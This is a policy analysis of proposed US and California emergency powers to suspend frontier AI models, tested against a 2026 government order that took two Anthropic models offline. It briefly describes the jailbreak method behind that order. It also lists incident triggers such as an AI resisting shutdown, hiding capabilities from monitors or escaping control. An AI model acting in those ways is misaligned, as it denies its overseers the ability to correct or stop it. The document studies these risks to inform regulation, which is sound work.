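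To issue a provisional order, the secretary needs only a preliminary determination that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", but must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue it, the secretary must make a written finding that includes the supporting facts and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

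The burden of proof stays with the government. If the company asks for a hearing, the secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. That standard is vague, and the secretary who issued the order, or someone the secretary appoints, judges whether the evidence meets it. The federal court in Washington can review a final order, but can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Courts can hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until a final order replaces it.

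The power covers development and internal use as well as release, so the secretary could act on an unreleased model. An order also extends to modified versions and to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

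#### A break-even test for auditors

The bill also includes a test close to the break-even calculation. The largest developers must hire licensed auditors to assess whether safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both.

If a standard only compares total benefits with total risk, a model can pass without a safeguard that is worth its cost. Suppose a model brings benefits of $10 billion a year and has an expected catastrophic loss of $5 billion a year. It would pass without a $100 million filter that would halve the expected loss, even though the filter would avert 25 times its cost. A better standard would also require every safeguard that averts more harm than it costs.

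If the auditors find an imminent catastrophic risk, they must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years need auditors, though the secretary can also issue orders against smaller developers. The government is therefore less likely to learn of such a risk if a smaller developer builds the model.

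Smaller developers would still have to report certain incidents. The bill improves on California's law by making loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights reportable even if nobody was hurt.

#### What would be left for the states

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, SB 315, as examples of the state measures the Act targets.

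A state power to shut down a model does not obviously fall into any of the three areas. If the bill passed as written, California might keep the shutdown power that Newsom wants but lose the independent tests and incident reports it would use to decide when to shut a model down. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors take the opposite approach and describe their plan as a floor that states can build on (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

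### A judge before the order

Anthropic's draft bill uses the same numbers as the FRONTIER Act but changes who decides. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before anyone could suspend a model. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

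Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that outside evaluators would have to register with the department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This would stop developers from paying more for a favorable result, but evaluators that hope to be hired again would still have a reason to please them.

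Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from an official with a grudge or weak evidence. But review takes time, and few judges can assess a claim about a model's abilities without help. A few days' delay would do no harm if the model were awaiting release and the company had to hold it until the judge ruled, but the government would need an order within hours against an agent already attacking other systems.

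In September, Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were negotiating another version, whose text was not yet public. The draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### A trigger that waits for an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act does away with probability altogether. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that it appeared days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident that the company called "unprecedented". The homeland security secretary could give orders only once a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Four kinds of event count:

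1. interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
2. unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
3. concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
4. loss of control, which includes any pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend.

This trigger is stricter than the FRONTIER Act's because it requires an incident. In the virus example, the secretary could do nothing before release, however strong the evidence. The trigger is also laxer, because an AI agent that ignored a hospital's instructions might meet it at once, even if nobody was injured and a repeat was unlikely. The main limit is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so the secretary would have to choose a mild measure for a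 mild incident.

The exception for testing could cause trouble because the OpenAI agent in the Medicare breach was an internal test model, so OpenAI could argue that the breach took place during structured testing. The bill defines red-teaming, a search for weaknesses by simulated attack, as testing in a "controlled environment", and the government could reply that the agent had left that environment. But the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Exempting only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment would be safer.

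The bill also tells the secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to slow, restrict or suspend a system when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident. This is a more cautious, "plausible" trigger, with a range of measures to suit the severity of the risk. But it applies to what companies must be technically able to do, while the secretary's own power to give orders still depends on an incident.

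An order has no expiry date. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request fails if the secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of its issue, but meanwhile it has to obey or risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The government must show that an incident happened, but it never has to show that the danger continues.

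### What "imminent" adds

Words such as "likely" and "material" describe how probable a harm is, while "imminent" also describes how soon it would happen. Probability and timing are separate, since a disaster can be almost certain but ten years away, or very improbable but possible tonight.

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, but does not make clear whether the risk or the disaster itself must be present or impending. On a literal reading, if a model poses a catastrophic risk today, the risk is "present" even if the disaster would not happen for years, and "imminent" adds almost nothing. Courts are usually reluctant to treat a word as redundant, so a judge might instead require the disaster to be close. If Congress wants to include present threats whose effects may come later, as the Supreme Court did in the hazardous waste case, it should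 say so in the definition.

The difference matters most for slow and hidden dangers. Suppose one model has a 0.5% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster this month, and another has a 10% chance of causing the same disaster in two years. If "imminent" means soon, the secretary can suspend only the first model, even though the second has an expected loss 20 times as large ($10 billion compared with $500 million).

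Imminence is also hard to prove when the danger is hidden. If a model inserted concealed flaws into the software it wrote, investigators might find the flaws without knowing when someone would exploit them. The government could show that harm was plausible, perhaps even likely, and still fail to show that it was imminent. AI that speeds up AI research poses a similar problem, because the danger comes from models that do not exist yet.

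There is still a good reason to use the word. An emergency power lets officials act first and hold the hearing later, which is justified only if waiting for the hearing would be dangerous, as it was with phenformin. If the harm is two years away and the proceedings take six months, the government has time to finish them before it acts.

That reasoning assumes that regulators can also act through ordinary proceedings, as they can for drugs. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors list audits, reports and fines for risks that are not yet imminent, but no slower procedure for suspending a model. A dangerous model could therefore stay on the market until the danger became imminent.

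A legislator could also define "imminent" by the last chance to prevent the harm rather than by its date. A risk could be imminent if the government might lose the ability to prevent the harm before ordinary proceedings could end. Suppose a company plans to publish a model's weights in two weeks, and experts expect the first serious misuse in a year. The last chance to act is in two weeks, so the risk is imminent under this definition. If the company hosted the model instead, the government could still have it withdrawn in six months, so the government should use the ordinary procedure.

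California's recommendations separate the two kinds of danger. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would order an immediate shutdown only in an emergency. A separate power would let it cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, "to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm". The cap better suits a danger that builds gradually, but it needs its own trigger. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

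### The directive of 12 June 2026

The US government has already forced a frontier model off the market, using a law that has no trigger for AI risk. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The government cited national security authorities and issued the order as an export control, a restriction meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners.

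The order did not mention American users, but they lost access too. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality.

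According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of this. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it.

Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous cyber abilities.

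Anthropic obeyed but argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. No developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The company also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

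The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

This account of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which lost the use of its products, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. But a developer cannot fix a danger it has not been told about. And if Anthropic was right about the other models, the suspension could have prevented very little harm.

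At the earlier invented rate of $200 million for a 90-day suspension, 19 days cost roughly $42 million. If the suspension averted 80% of a $1 billion loss, it was worth its cost when the chance of the harm in those 19 days was above about 5%. If it averted only 10%, because rivals offered the same help, the break-even probability was about 42%. With users in the hundreds of millions, the true cost may have been much higher, which would raise both break-even probabilities.

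### What each text would have required

Under the EU's law, a reported jailbreak could have given the scientific panel reason to suspect a risk. The natural next step would have been a demand for documents or an evaluation. But a few minor vulnerabilities that other models could also find would hardly amount to a "serious and substantiated concern".

SB 53 would have had little effect. It gives California no power to suspend a model, and a developer would probably not have had to report a jailbreak that injured nobody.

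Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could have ordered restrictions on Fable 5 only after determining, at least provisionally, that it posed an imminent risk of a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The evidence that Anthropic described falls far short of this. The secretary would also have had to state the preliminary basis for the order, what made the model dangerous, and the conditions for lifting the order. It could have restricted one kind of use, such as work on other people's code, instead of barring all users.

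The bill is unclear about whether a model's help with weapons counts when a rival's public model offers the same help. It counts only help that is "not publicly available", which could exclude anything GPT-5.5 offers to the public. But a separate exception for published information applies only if people can find that information somewhere "other than a foundation model", the bill's term for a general-purpose model. Anthropic would have used the first phrase to argue that its rival's abilities made its own harmless. The government could have used the second to argue that Congress did not want developers to excuse themselves by citing each other's models. Congress should use the same baseline in both places.

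The models might not have returned any sooner under the bill. If the secretary had served a provisional order on 12 June and Anthropic had not asked for a hearing, the order could have lasted until 27 July. A hearing requested on the first day could have taken until 12 July. The quickest route would have been to ask the secretary to rescind the order, and the secretary would have had to answer within 14 days, by 26 June. All 19 days of the actual suspension could have passed before the government had to make a full finding or face an ordinary court challenge.

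The government might also have avoided the bill's procedure. Section 8 would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but the June order rested on national security and export control. If officials could defend the order on those grounds alone, the bill's limits would not apply. A strict trigger on one power can therefore lead officials to use another power that has no trigger.

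Anthropic's draft would close more of that gap, because it would bar every other department and official from suspending a model. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to bring its evidence to a judge before Fable 5 went offline. On the known facts, the department would very likely have lost, though a judge might have seen classified evidence that the company never saw. The draft is less certain to block an order limited to foreign users, since the government could call that a restriction on exports.

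Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government would have had no power to act if testers found the jailbreak in a structured exercise, because that would not have been a covered incident. If someone used it outside a test, the government could argue that the model was pursuing a goal its developer had not intended, which is one definition of loss of control. A proportionate response to a few minor vulnerabilities would then have been to block the technique or suspend the accounts using it.

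The SAFE AI Act's sponsors want emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", and minor flaws that were already known do not seem to meet that standard. Whether California's phrase "in an emergency" covered them would depend on how the legislature defined an emergency. In Britain, ministers could only have asked the company to act.

### Whether the proposed powers are too broad or too narrow

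Opponents of broad powers can cite June as evidence of how officials act without a clear trigger. Anthropic's objection to the jailbreak standard is sound. If every safeguard has some weakness, a law that allows suspension for any weakness always gives officials grounds to act, so they can choose their targets. An administration could use such a law to punish a company it disliked or to help that company's rivals.

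The FRONTIER Act reduces this danger by requiring reasons, but its secretary both makes the finding and judges the challenge to it, and courts review the decision only deferentially. A company could win in the end and still lose customers who could not wait 45 days. Requiring a judge's approval within a few days of a provisional order would protect companies better without delaying the first response to a real emergency.

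Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date. Adding one would also help, because Congress would have to review how officials had used the power before renewing it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that a wider discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan in June put a three-year limit on its provisions for CAISI, the federal centre that works on AI standards.

Opponents of narrow powers object most visibly to the 50-death threshold. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics called Anthropic's draft autocratic and accused it of letting technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. The accusation is partly unfair, because a threshold for emergency action does not make smaller disasters acceptable, and other laws still apply to them. But the threshold produces odd results. A model almost certain to kill 40 people (about 40 expected deaths)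 would not meet it, while one with a 1% chance of killing 60 (0.6 expected deaths) might.

Legislators could require a lower probability for greater harms, as the D.C. Circuit did for leaded petrol. They would then not have to set a fixed number of deaths, but companies would find it harder to predict when regulators could intervene.

A more serious objection is that proof of an imminent catastrophe may come too late. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that the November proposals from California and Congress assume someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe and act on it. It asks what evidence would count, who has the authority and whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedure. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors hesitated even though the bank was failing in a familiar way.

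Anthropic, which wrote the narrowest text, would be one of the few companies subject to it, and had lost two products to a government order four months earlier. The company therefore has useful experience of a bad order, but also a reason to make any order difficult to issue. It calls its proposals "sensible policies", a claim legislators can test by asking what the draft would let the government do about a danger that is credible and severe but not yet imminent.
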